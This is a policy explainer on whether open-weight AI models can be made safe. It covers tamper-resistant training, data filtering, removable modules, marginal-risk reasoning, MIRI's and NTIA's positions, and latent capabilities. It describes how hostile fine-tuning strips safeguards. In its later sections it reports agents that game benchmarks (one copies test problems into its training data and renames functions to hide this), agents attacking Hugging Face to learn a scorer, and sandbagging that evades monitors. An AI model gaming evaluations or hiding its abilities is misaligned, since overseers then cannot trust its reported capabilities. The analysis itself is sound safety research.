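Unlearning is further training that aims to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, but in practice it mostly hides that knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards hard to remove by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and reported that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), two later studies by other teams found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made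 the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

*TamperBench* (2026) introduces a standard set of attacks. It notes that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. In its own tests, defences added after a model's main training also largely failed. Claims that a defence resists tampering therefore deserve little confidence until people other than its inventors have tried to break it.

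### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learns a subject is harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. To build a filter, they used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those used in a final stage. A less strict version used a second program in the final stage to restore documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

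The filtered models scored near chance on one form of a biology test and showed no apparent loss in unrelated abilities. The team then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about risky biology. According to the explainer, they still scored well below the unfiltered model. The team says the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

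Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. A hospital that fine-tuned a model protected only by circuit breaking could therefore disable the protection by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. At that pace, 500 steps would take less than an hour. The team thinks good training material may be a larger obstacle, since the biology documents came from a project that cost over $200,000, though that sum also covered test questions. The team says researchers don't yet understand how much effort an attacker would need to put into the data.

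The filter also cannot prevent a user from supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a model and gave the models they tested a passage containing the answer to each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one then did well. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

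In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a document to give the model can also read it, so the model adds little. This is true of their test, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the passage. The reply is less convincing for a task such as comparing twenty papers to find out why an experiment failed, because a user who has all the papers may still need an expert to interpret them.

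### Larger models and removable modules

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford studied this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. Since a useful document may contain a few unwanted sentences, they filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents.

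Filtering medical tokens out of the training data had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering out whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing to restore that knowledge. In a direct test of hostile fine-tuning, filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

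Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second model for them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the companies AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a cheaper solution. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model's shared core. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the core learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main test). Deleting the module then removes much of what the model learned about virology.

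The team tested this in a model with 800 million weights, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, and used a fifth of the training compute. A developer could keep the virology module for vetted customers of a hosted service and publish the weights without it.

GRAM also tolerates gaps in labelling. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tests a related method, calls the need for good labels on huge amounts of text a critical challenge for filtering. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the filtered model predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. The GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, so it had learned less of the restricted material, but still a good deal.

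The evidence that GRAM resists attack is weaker. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the removed ability. Resistance increased with model size up to five billion weights, but larger models were trained on more data and attacked with the same amount, so part of the improvement may come from a relatively weaker attack. The team has not tested how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The deleted modules would also be a target for theft, since anyone who obtained the virology module could add it back to the published core.

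### Separating useful biology from dangerous biology

A filter has to leave enough biology for the model to be useful to a hospital or a drug company while removing what would help someone build a weapon. When O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their models had kept harmless biology, they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the risky material. Their models may therefore be harmless partly because they are poor at virology in general.

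A more precise filter would be more useful, but its protection might not last. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research so far and found that removing whole fields of science can create durable safeguards, but that removing narrower topics has not done so. Rathi and Radford's separation of medicine from biology is an encouraging exception, though medicine is still a very large field.

Casper and colleagues also count gpt-oss as a case in which filtering failed. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology texts in its training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. But a model can still learn a lot from half of a large literature, so this is weak evidence about the effect of removing nearly all of it.

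The harder problem is that a capable model may infer what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford give the early example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases. Newer models are much better at reasoning from general knowledge. In Esvelt's test with mirror bacteria, a model questioned by an expert who knew the answer reached much of an unpublished conclusion. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved as harmless.

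Filtering should be more effective against facts that nobody can deduce. A model may infer from general biology that temperature matters in a procedure, but someone had to measure which temperature works, and perhaps only a few papers report it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Filtering would work less well once models could reason well enough to plan experiments and interpret the results for their users, who could then measure the missing values themselves.

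Offensive hacking skills may be even harder to separate from defensive ones, since attackers and software makers use the same skills to find flaws. Moonshot's reported removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro could be a valuable full-scale test if outside teams measured how much defensive skill the model lost and how much it would cost to restore its ability to attack.

### Whether anything can fix the problem

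Mowshowitz made the strong claim in a July 2026 heading on thezvi, "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He calls this a fact about the world, but accepts that people can disagree about how capable a model must be before it applies. He says that threshold has turned out higher than he expected. His reason for the claim is that users can easily remove an open model's restrictions and safety mechanisms. This describes refusals well, but it applies less well to filtered training, where an attacker has to supply missing knowledge rather than remove a mechanism.

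Petropoulos and colleagues concede that tamper resistance and unlearning have problems but write that it is "far too early to dismiss their efficacy". In Anthropic's reply to the industry letter, Amodei says it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models but calls the modular training research promising. He is not a neutral judge of that research, because Anthropic helped to carry it out.

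Mowshowitz's claim that no safeguard is permanent is literally true. Casper and colleagues agree that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and say developers can only hope to make this sufficiently burdensome. But a safeguard that can be removed can still work if restoring a dangerous ability to the published model costs at least as much as obtaining an equally dangerous model another way, such as by training one. In that case, publishing the weights has not made the attacker's task any cheaper.

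Present safeguards are probably far from that standard. Suppose training a dangerous model costs $50 million, an invented figure. If an attacker already has suitable documents and can restore a filtered model for $100, R would have to rise by a factor of 500,000 to match T. If the attacker first has to spend $200,000 on data, R would have to rise by a factor of 250. The true factor is unknown because nobody has measured R for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

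Only one person has to pay to restore an ability that a safeguard removed, since that person can share the altered weights. Thousands of models without refusals are available partly because many people dislike refusals for harmless reasons. Far fewer people would want to rebuild a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and publish the result, and Hugging Face could delete their upload. But a single copy might be enough, so the cost of restoring the knowledge has to deter the best-funded person willing to share it, not just a typical terrorist. The cost of getting the same ability without breaking the safeguard may also fall quickly. If another developer publishes an equally capable model without a filter, anyone can download that model instead, and the first developer's safeguard no longer protects anyone.

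No current safeguard is known to be sufficient for a model with seriously dangerous abilities. The evidence does not rule out a sufficient one in the future, since researchers have only recently begun to test filtering on large models and the early results improve with model size. The lack of a proven safeguard is enough for a hard-line opponent to oppose publishing a dangerous model now, because its weights could not be recalled if the safeguard failed. To justify never publishing such a model, the opponent would have to show that no safeguard could ever be sufficient.

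### A result that should change a hard-liner's mind

A reasonable biosecurity hard-liner should change their mind if a filtered model near the frontier withstood a serious attack by independent teams. The model would have to be good at reasoning and ordinary biology, so that general weakness could not explain its failures in dangerous biology. The teams would need at least the computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. They should also be free to fine-tune the model, give it scientific papers and browsing tools, and combine these methods, since the combination broke every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

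The test should also have novices and trained biologists attempt safe laboratory tasks with either the attacked model, an unfiltered model or the web alone. If the unfiltered model helped them and the attacked model did not, that would be strong evidence that the filter had removed the model's ability to help. If neither model helped, the result would provide little evidence about the filter.

A few failed attacks would not be enough, because even if ten independent teams all failed, a similar team's chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts. Even then, the figure would apply only to current methods, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that such attacks give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case. The model might have latent capabilities, which stay hidden until later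 methods bring them out. A hard-liner could therefore also ask that R rise with each larger model and stay high as attackers improve. Supporters of open release, in turn, should reconsider if a large filtered model recovered the dangerous knowledge from ordinary textbooks alone, because better filtering would then probably not make later models safe.

MIRI would have little reason to be persuaded by any of this, because it mainly fears a model's goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Some researchers try to shape those tendencies during the main training instead. The explainer describes an experiment in which adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, although later training weakened the effect.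 To satisfy MIRI, a developer would have to show that such good behaviour reflects the model's actual goals and survives fine-tuning by people who want the model to behave differently.

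## Marginal-risk reasoning and the case against it

A safeguard that attackers can remove may still be good enough if removing it is as hard as getting the same ability elsewhere. Supporters of open release make a similar comparison for whole models. They look at marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and already released models make possible. If a terrorist could learn just as much from a search engine or last year's open model, they argue, withholding this year's model would not protect anyone.

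Marginal-risk reasoning has a lot in its favor. A release causes only the risk it adds beyond what already exists, and without some comparison almost any technology would look too dangerous to allow. If the only test were whether something could help a poisoner, chemistry textbooks would have to be banned too. The difficulty is choosing what to compare a release with.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

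In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 colleagues turned the idea into a checklist. The group included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub as well as academics. One of the threats they worked through was the automated search for flaws in software:

1. **Identify the threat.** Analysts say who would misuse a model, how, and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or state-backed teams use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
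2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already have free tools such as Metasploit, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until something breaks. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to cover them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies scan their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
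4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 the group knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open model. A company can monitor a closed model more easily, but it may struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Models can also help defenders, for example by making fuzzers test more of a program.
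6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders must keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models must not shift the balance sharply towards attackers.

The group concluded that the marginal risk was low. It reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. The checklist therefore doesn't always support release.

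For software flaws, the fourth step would look different now. By ExploitBench scores, Kimi K3 was moderately more capable than the earlier open model GLM-5.2. Compared with the leading closed models, it added no ability but removed the monitoring. The increase is much larger compared with Metasploit, which cannot plan and carry out a 32-step attack by itself, as Kimi K3 once did. All three comparisons are legitimate, but reporting only one can make the release look trivial or alarming.

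### The US government's 2024 report

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the US Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study and received 332 public comments. Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should look at marginal risk. They included Meta and Microsoft, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

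According to NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of the resulting report, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already public.

These conditions exclude some real dangers. If users can easily trick a closed model into helping with virology, an open model that gives the same help may add little risk under the first condition, but both models are still dangerous. NTIA recognized this problem and wrote that the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models, and that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

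NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The agency considered restricting, monitoring or actively promoting open weights, and chose monitoring. It recommended that the government fund research on the risks, measure how long open models take to match closed ones, and set thresholds for action. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* kept open the option of restricting some classes of weights later, but developers could keep publishing in the meantime.

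President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for open-weight models, and growing White House support for American leadership in them. US policy in late 2026 is unsettled, and the main proposals don't rely on marginal risk. The ban that officials reportedly considered in July 2026 depended on a model's country of origin. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act and the rival FRONTIER Act would let the government respond to serious incidents or threats without first assessing how much a model added to existing dangers. CAISI does something like NTIA's monitoring by testing open models and comparing them with closed ones.

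### Ten small increases

NTIA's third condition compares each new model with the weights already public. This baseline rises whenever someone publishes a more dangerous model, so a series of small increases can add up to one that nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose a regulator accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the last one, and each developer uses the full allowance:

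| Releases so far | Risk (original = 1) | Increase over the last release | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |

If each release raises the risk by 10%, then after ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the original, even though every developer obeyed the rule. Current tests would probably not detect each increase. The laboratory trial of 153 novices would usually have missed even a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a 10% increase.

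The example assumes that every release adds risk. But a second model that only matches the first adds very little, because people who want to misuse it could have used the first one instead. The risk keeps growing only if new models are more capable, cheaper or easier to misuse than the ones already available.

A baseline fixed at a date before such models existed would stop this gradual rise. If the regulator allowed a total increase of 50% over the original risk, the first four releases would pass and the fifth would fail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses a fixed baseline for biology. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the "High" level by comparing the help the model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules,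 uses the same date. A model therefore can't fall below High merely because rivals have published equally helpful ones.

The choice of baseline also affects how researchers should design a trial. In the laboratory trial, the comparison group had the web but no models, which is close to a fixed baseline. To test NTIA's third condition, researchers would have to give that group the best open model already released. Reflection AI's small trial came closer by comparing its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3. A new model could look dangerous compared with the web and harmless compared with existing models, and both findings could be correct.

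A fixed baseline, however, can block releases even when doing so would prevent almost no harm. If one developer published a model that doubled the original risk, every later model of equal ability would exceed the 50% limit. A regulator could avoid this by treating the 50% as a budget shared by all developers. A release that added no risk would use none of the budget and could go ahead at any time, while one that added risk could go ahead only if enough of the budget were left.

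Such a budget would still count only the risk that each release causes, but it would also limit the total. The moving baseline is therefore a good objection to comparing each release only with the last one, but not to marginal-risk reasoning in general. The budget would be hard to run in practice, because it would need much finer measurements than any trial has produced and a developer in another country could use up all of it with one release.

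### What OpenAI may do when a rival is less careful

A fixed baseline can settle whether a model is dangerous without settling how much protection it needs. On protection, OpenAI takes other companies' behaviour into account. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a clause for cases where another developer releases a model at the High level, or at the more dangerous "Critical" level, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it demands for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

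- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking. The announcement links to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which summarises the clause as "we may adjust our requirements". The wording may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

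The requirement that a company stay more protective than its least careful rival prevents a race to the bottom. But the requirement is very weak if that rival has published its weights, because almost any safeguard on a hosted model is more protective than refusals that users can remove.

The main limit is then that OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is a marginal-risk test with a moving baseline, because the overall risk already includes the rival's model. If a dangerous model is already free to download, weaker safeguards on OpenAI's hosted model might add little risk. The open release would then have made a closed model less safe as well, a harm that can't be seen by comparing the two models.

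### Developers as judges of their own releases

OpenAI would make all of these judgements itself. An internal group advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The company may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Özcan and colleagues, who want tiered release rather than a ban, object more broadly that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They add that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own safety framework or whether the framework works. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced models of the time with open weights but published no assessment of them against its own framework.

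Honest developers would still make mistakes, and the most optimistic one would decide for everyone. Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 41%. After that, the other four can truthfully say that their own models would add little risk.

This objection is right about how companies work now, but it doesn't apply to marginal-risk analysis done by others. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published it, which shows that government institutes can do at least the part of the analysis that assesses a model's abilities. But neither institute could have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing the model.

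### Missing evidence and the burden of proof

In its comment to NTIA, the software-hosting company GitHub wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but a lack of evidence for a large risk does not show that the risk is small. Özcan and colleagues make this objection, writing that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety" and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

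The checklist itself doesn't require anyone to make this mistake. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* judged six of seven studies of misuse incomplete, but added that their analysis was not necessarily flawed. The studies had not shown, on their own, that open models increase the risk.

A negative result is more reassuring when the study was more likely to detect a real effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model doubles a novice's odds of success and a 50% chance that it has no effect. A trial then finds no significant difference. If the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, as in the laboratory study, and the usual 5% chance of a false positive, that person's estimate that the model doubles the odds should fall only to about 40%.

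When the evidence is this weak, the outcome depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. NTIA found too little evidence to support either side, so developers could keep publishing weights. MIRI (2024) instead wanted a rule that would let developers publish only if they could be confident of causing no significant harm.

NTIA acknowledged that, under its approach, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model's release, when nobody can recall its weights.

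A strict burden of proof on developers has the opposite problem. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose tool will never contribute to serious harm, so a regulator who demanded such proof could block anything new. A better rule would make the required confidence depend on how bad the harm could be. Under the earlier formula for waiting, a developer should publish at once only if the chance of danger, q, is below b/H, the benefit of early release divided by the possible harm. The developer would need to be more than 98% sure the model is safe if the harm is 50 times the benefit, and more than 99.9% sure if it is 1,000 times the benefit.

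This rule is compatible with marginal-risk reasoning, as long as H includes only harm that would not have happened anyway. A supporter of the checklist could therefore accept a heavy burden of proof for a model that might add a lot of harm, and a light one for a model much like those already public. Özcan and colleagues' objection is a good answer to people who treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that comparing risks is a mistake.

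### Catastrophes too rare to measure

Waiting for better data won't help much with the worst outcomes, because they are too rare. Suppose capable open models have been available for three years without a catastrophe. If the yearly risk is constant, this record rules out only a risk above 63% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, the 10% increase in the regulator's example, would take tens of thousands of years.

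Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect knowledge of what future models can do.

The usual reply is that analysts can study the steps that could lead to a catastrophe instead of counting catastrophes. Engineers estimate the chance of a rare aircraft accident partly from how often individual components fail. Similarly, researchers can test whether a model helps people grow cells or break into a network.

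Marginal-risk reasoning works reasonably well for known threats, but small effects on individual steps can combine into a large one. If an attack has five steps and a model makes success at each 10% more likely, success at all five becomes 61% more likely. A trial too small to detect the 10% increase at each step would also miss the 61% increase unless it tested the whole sequence.

Step-by-step analysis works much less well for threats that nobody has identified. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* admits that its checklist does not account for these "unknown unknowns". OpenAI used to treat them as a separate category but dropped it in the 2025 framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another forum post, objects that OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once such threats become known, which defeats the purpose of the category. Revising the rules later makes some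 sense for a hosted model, because the developer can still add safeguards, but it would come too late for weights that are already public.

Anyone can claim that a new technology might pose an unknown threat. This claim should count for more when a model is far more capable than anything already public, because people have had no chance to discover what such a model can do, and for little when thousands of people have already used a similar one. It is therefore a reason for particular caution about large jumps in capability, but it doesn't justify opposing every near-frontier release equally.

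Marginal-risk analysis gives almost no guidance on loss of control. The checklist covers only intentional misuse, and Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues set AI takeover aside in a footnote as speculative. If takeover were included, the result would depend almost entirely on the baseline. Practically all of the risk that an AI system escapes human control is new compared with 2021, but publishing another model's weights might add very little risk if several companies were already about to lose control of their own closed systems. MIRI fears the latter scenario, so using its forecast as the baseline could justify the releases MIRI opposes.

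## Why some opponents will not call current open models safe

Opponents of open release could get a more sympathetic hearing by saying that today's open models are acceptable and only later ones will be too dangerous. MIRI made a version of this concession in 2024. Mowshowitz, by contrast, calls open frontier models unsafe in his heading, with no exception for current ones. The main technical reason not to make the concession is that a developer judges a release once, but people can keep finding new abilities in the model for years. Other reasons are political and depend on how quickly governments act and what it takes to make them act.

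### What MIRI conceded in 2024

In March 2024, MIRI told NTIA that current AI systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it called outside researchers' access "an important consideration in favor of current models being made more open". To set a precedent for later models, it nonetheless asked that developers publish weights only when confident that doing so would cause no significant harm.

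MIRI thought the models of 2024 might already help malicious people more than a search engine could, by tailoring explanations to the user and combining information from many sources. It named engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as the most severe near-term dangers.

MIRI also described what could justify confidence that a model is safe to release. To test for misuse, outside evaluators would improve the model by every available method and try to get its help with dangerous tasks. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had brought out its full abilities, the weights might be safe to release. MIRI knew of no adequate test for harm that a model might cause on its own. Researchers might one day understand a model's inner workings well enough to show that it has no mechanism for a task such as finding security flaws. Nobody could do this in 2024, and MIRI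 pointed out that someone with the weights could add the missing ability by fine-tuning.

MIRI was also sceptical of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies, which it thought still involved a lot of guesswork. It said a developer should be able to show, with scientific rigour, that its tests bring out a model's full abilities, resemble the real dangers, and cover every way the model could do unacceptable harm.

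The US government's threshold for oversight at the time was 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training computation). MIRI considered this adequate for the moment but estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in March 2024 would take about 6 × 10^24, a sixteenth as much, by November 2026. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator that could lower the threshold quickly and base it on forecasts.

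MIRI has since worked to halt the development of more capable AI. Its 2024 concession covered the models of that time, and it is unclear whether MIRI would extend it to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can do far more.

### Abilities that appear after release

Meta's Llama-3-405B shows how later methods can bring out a model's latent capabilities. When Meta published the weights in July 2024, there was no cheap public method for training a model to reason at length before it answers. In February 2025, researchers released s1, a dataset of about 1,000 worked examples of such reasoning. Fine-tuning on so few examples costs very little, so anyone with a copy of Llama could now train it to reason this way. Meta could not have tested for this before releasing the weights, because the dataset did not exist yet.

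A simple calculation shows what this means for a safety test. Suppose a model scores m points below the level at which it would be dangerous, and new methods add g points a year to what a skilled user can get from it. It becomes dangerous after

m / g

years. With a margin of 10 points and a gain of 4 points a year, both invented, that takes two and a half years. The developer of a closed model can retest it every few months and withdraw it in time. The developer of an open model has to leave a large enough margin for as long as anyone might use the weights. If that is five years, the margin has to be 20 points.

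Nobody knows g in advance, and it may not stay constant. The gains might shrink once people have found the easiest improvements, in which case an old model might never become dangerous. Neither opponents nor developers can show whether it will.

The Llama example also shows a weakness in the argument. By February 2025 DeepSeek had published R1, an open model that already reasoned at length and was much cheaper to run, so an improved Llama offered criminals little new. As long as developers keep publishing better models, hidden abilities in old ones add little danger. Those abilities would matter more if near-frontier releases stopped, for example because of China's proposed export controls. The last models published before the stop would then be the best available to anyone without access to a closed model, and new methods would keep improving them. This is a reason to stop releases some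 distance short of the dangerous level, but it gives a single company little reason to withhold a model that its rivals will soon match.

### Agents that train other models

Latent capabilities would be easier to bring out if AI agents could do the work. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can carry out post-training, which turns a raw "base" model into a useful assistant. Each agent was given a base model and had ten hours on one H100 chip, with internet access, to raise the model's score on a test. It had to choose its own method and find its own training data. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics, programming and health advice. The overall score is a weighted average over all 28 combinations of model and test.

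Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 468* that Locus, a system from the start-up Intology that runs on Claude Opus 5, had scored 44.7%. Clark expects a system to pass the 51.1% average of the developers' own versions of the four models before the end of 2026.

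| Version of the four small models | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Base models, untrained but shown a few examples | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Trained by Locus, running on Opus 5 | 44.7% |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1% |

Only part of the rise from 9.9% to 44.7% came from better underlying models, because Locus adds its own software to Opus 5. About half of the gain since March came from that software. This is an example of latent capability, since Intology got much more out of a finished model without changing its weights.

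The early scores are also weak evidence of new abilities. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few examples raises their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Opus 4.6 raised the average on a test of using software tools from 1.5% to 75.9%. Its models averaged 25.5% on graduate-level science questions, about what guessing would achieve. The scores above 30% are harder to explain by formatting alone.

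Even so, these results don't show that an agent could make a frontier open model dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 700 times as many weights as the largest of the four models, and Moonshot has already made the easiest gains by post-training it. The tests also don't measure any dangerous skills.

Agents have occasionally beaten the developers by specialising a model. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on the tool-use test, against 67% for Google's own version, which has to be good at many other things too. Losing general ability may not bother an attacker who wants only one skill. But the agent needed an automatic score to check whether each change had helped. The benchmark is therefore more worrying for hacking, where a practice network can provide such a score, than for biology, where someone training a model to help make a virus would need laboratory results.

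Each run costs little. Rank and colleagues put the chip rental at up to $30, and by their figures Opus 4.6's fees add another $21 to $27. Locus has done better with more computing. Given over 4,000 hours of chip time, which would cost at least $10,000 at the same rates, it produced versions of the smallest model that together outperformed the developer's own.

A company with a closed model could refuse to let its agents do such work for a suspicious customer, but open models can now do it too. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system, running on the open-weight GLM-5.2, that suggests training strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the process at a time to see what helps. It scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for GLM-5.2 in ordinary coding software and 36.2% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could therefore use one open model to improve another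 without any provider seeing it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also hide an ability during the developer's tests. MIRI warned in 2024 that models could come to recognise evaluations and behave differently during them, and gave Claude 3 Opus as an early example. The example was weak evidence of danger, since a model can notice a test without changing what it does.

The evidence that models act on what they know about a test is now stronger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how a scorer worked. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues flagged Opus 4.6 for breaking the rules on training data in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed their functions, apparently to disguise the copying. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the detected cheating did not raise the results.

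In these cases the agents acted to raise their scores. A safety test has the opposite problem, because a dangerous model can pass by doing badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gasteiger and colleagues in which models sandbagged machine-learning experiments without automated monitors detecting it. The study shows that models can sandbag, but not that they do so unprompted to get themselves released.

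Developers can partly guard against sandbagging by fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks before they publish it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did the same with its open-weight model Inkling and also had four outside organisations test it. According to Clark, the versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with weapons or hacking and performed about as well as existing open models. These tests can reveal abilities a model does not show by default, but only those that current methods can bring out.

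Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts that release is irreversible and proposes releasing models in stages. A developer might first offer a model as a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines, and publish the weights last. Outsiders could then look for hidden abilities while the developer could still withdraw the model. Staged release would help with abilities that people discover within months. It would not have helped Meta much unless the company had waited until the following February.

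### Precedent and slow laws

Some opponents want a rule before anyone can prove it is needed, because they expect proof to come too late. MIRI's request for a precedent is an example. If the public gets used to developers releasing whatever they like, a later restriction will look like taking away a right. Critics who accept one model after another could have the same effect, since each acceptance raises the baseline for the next model.

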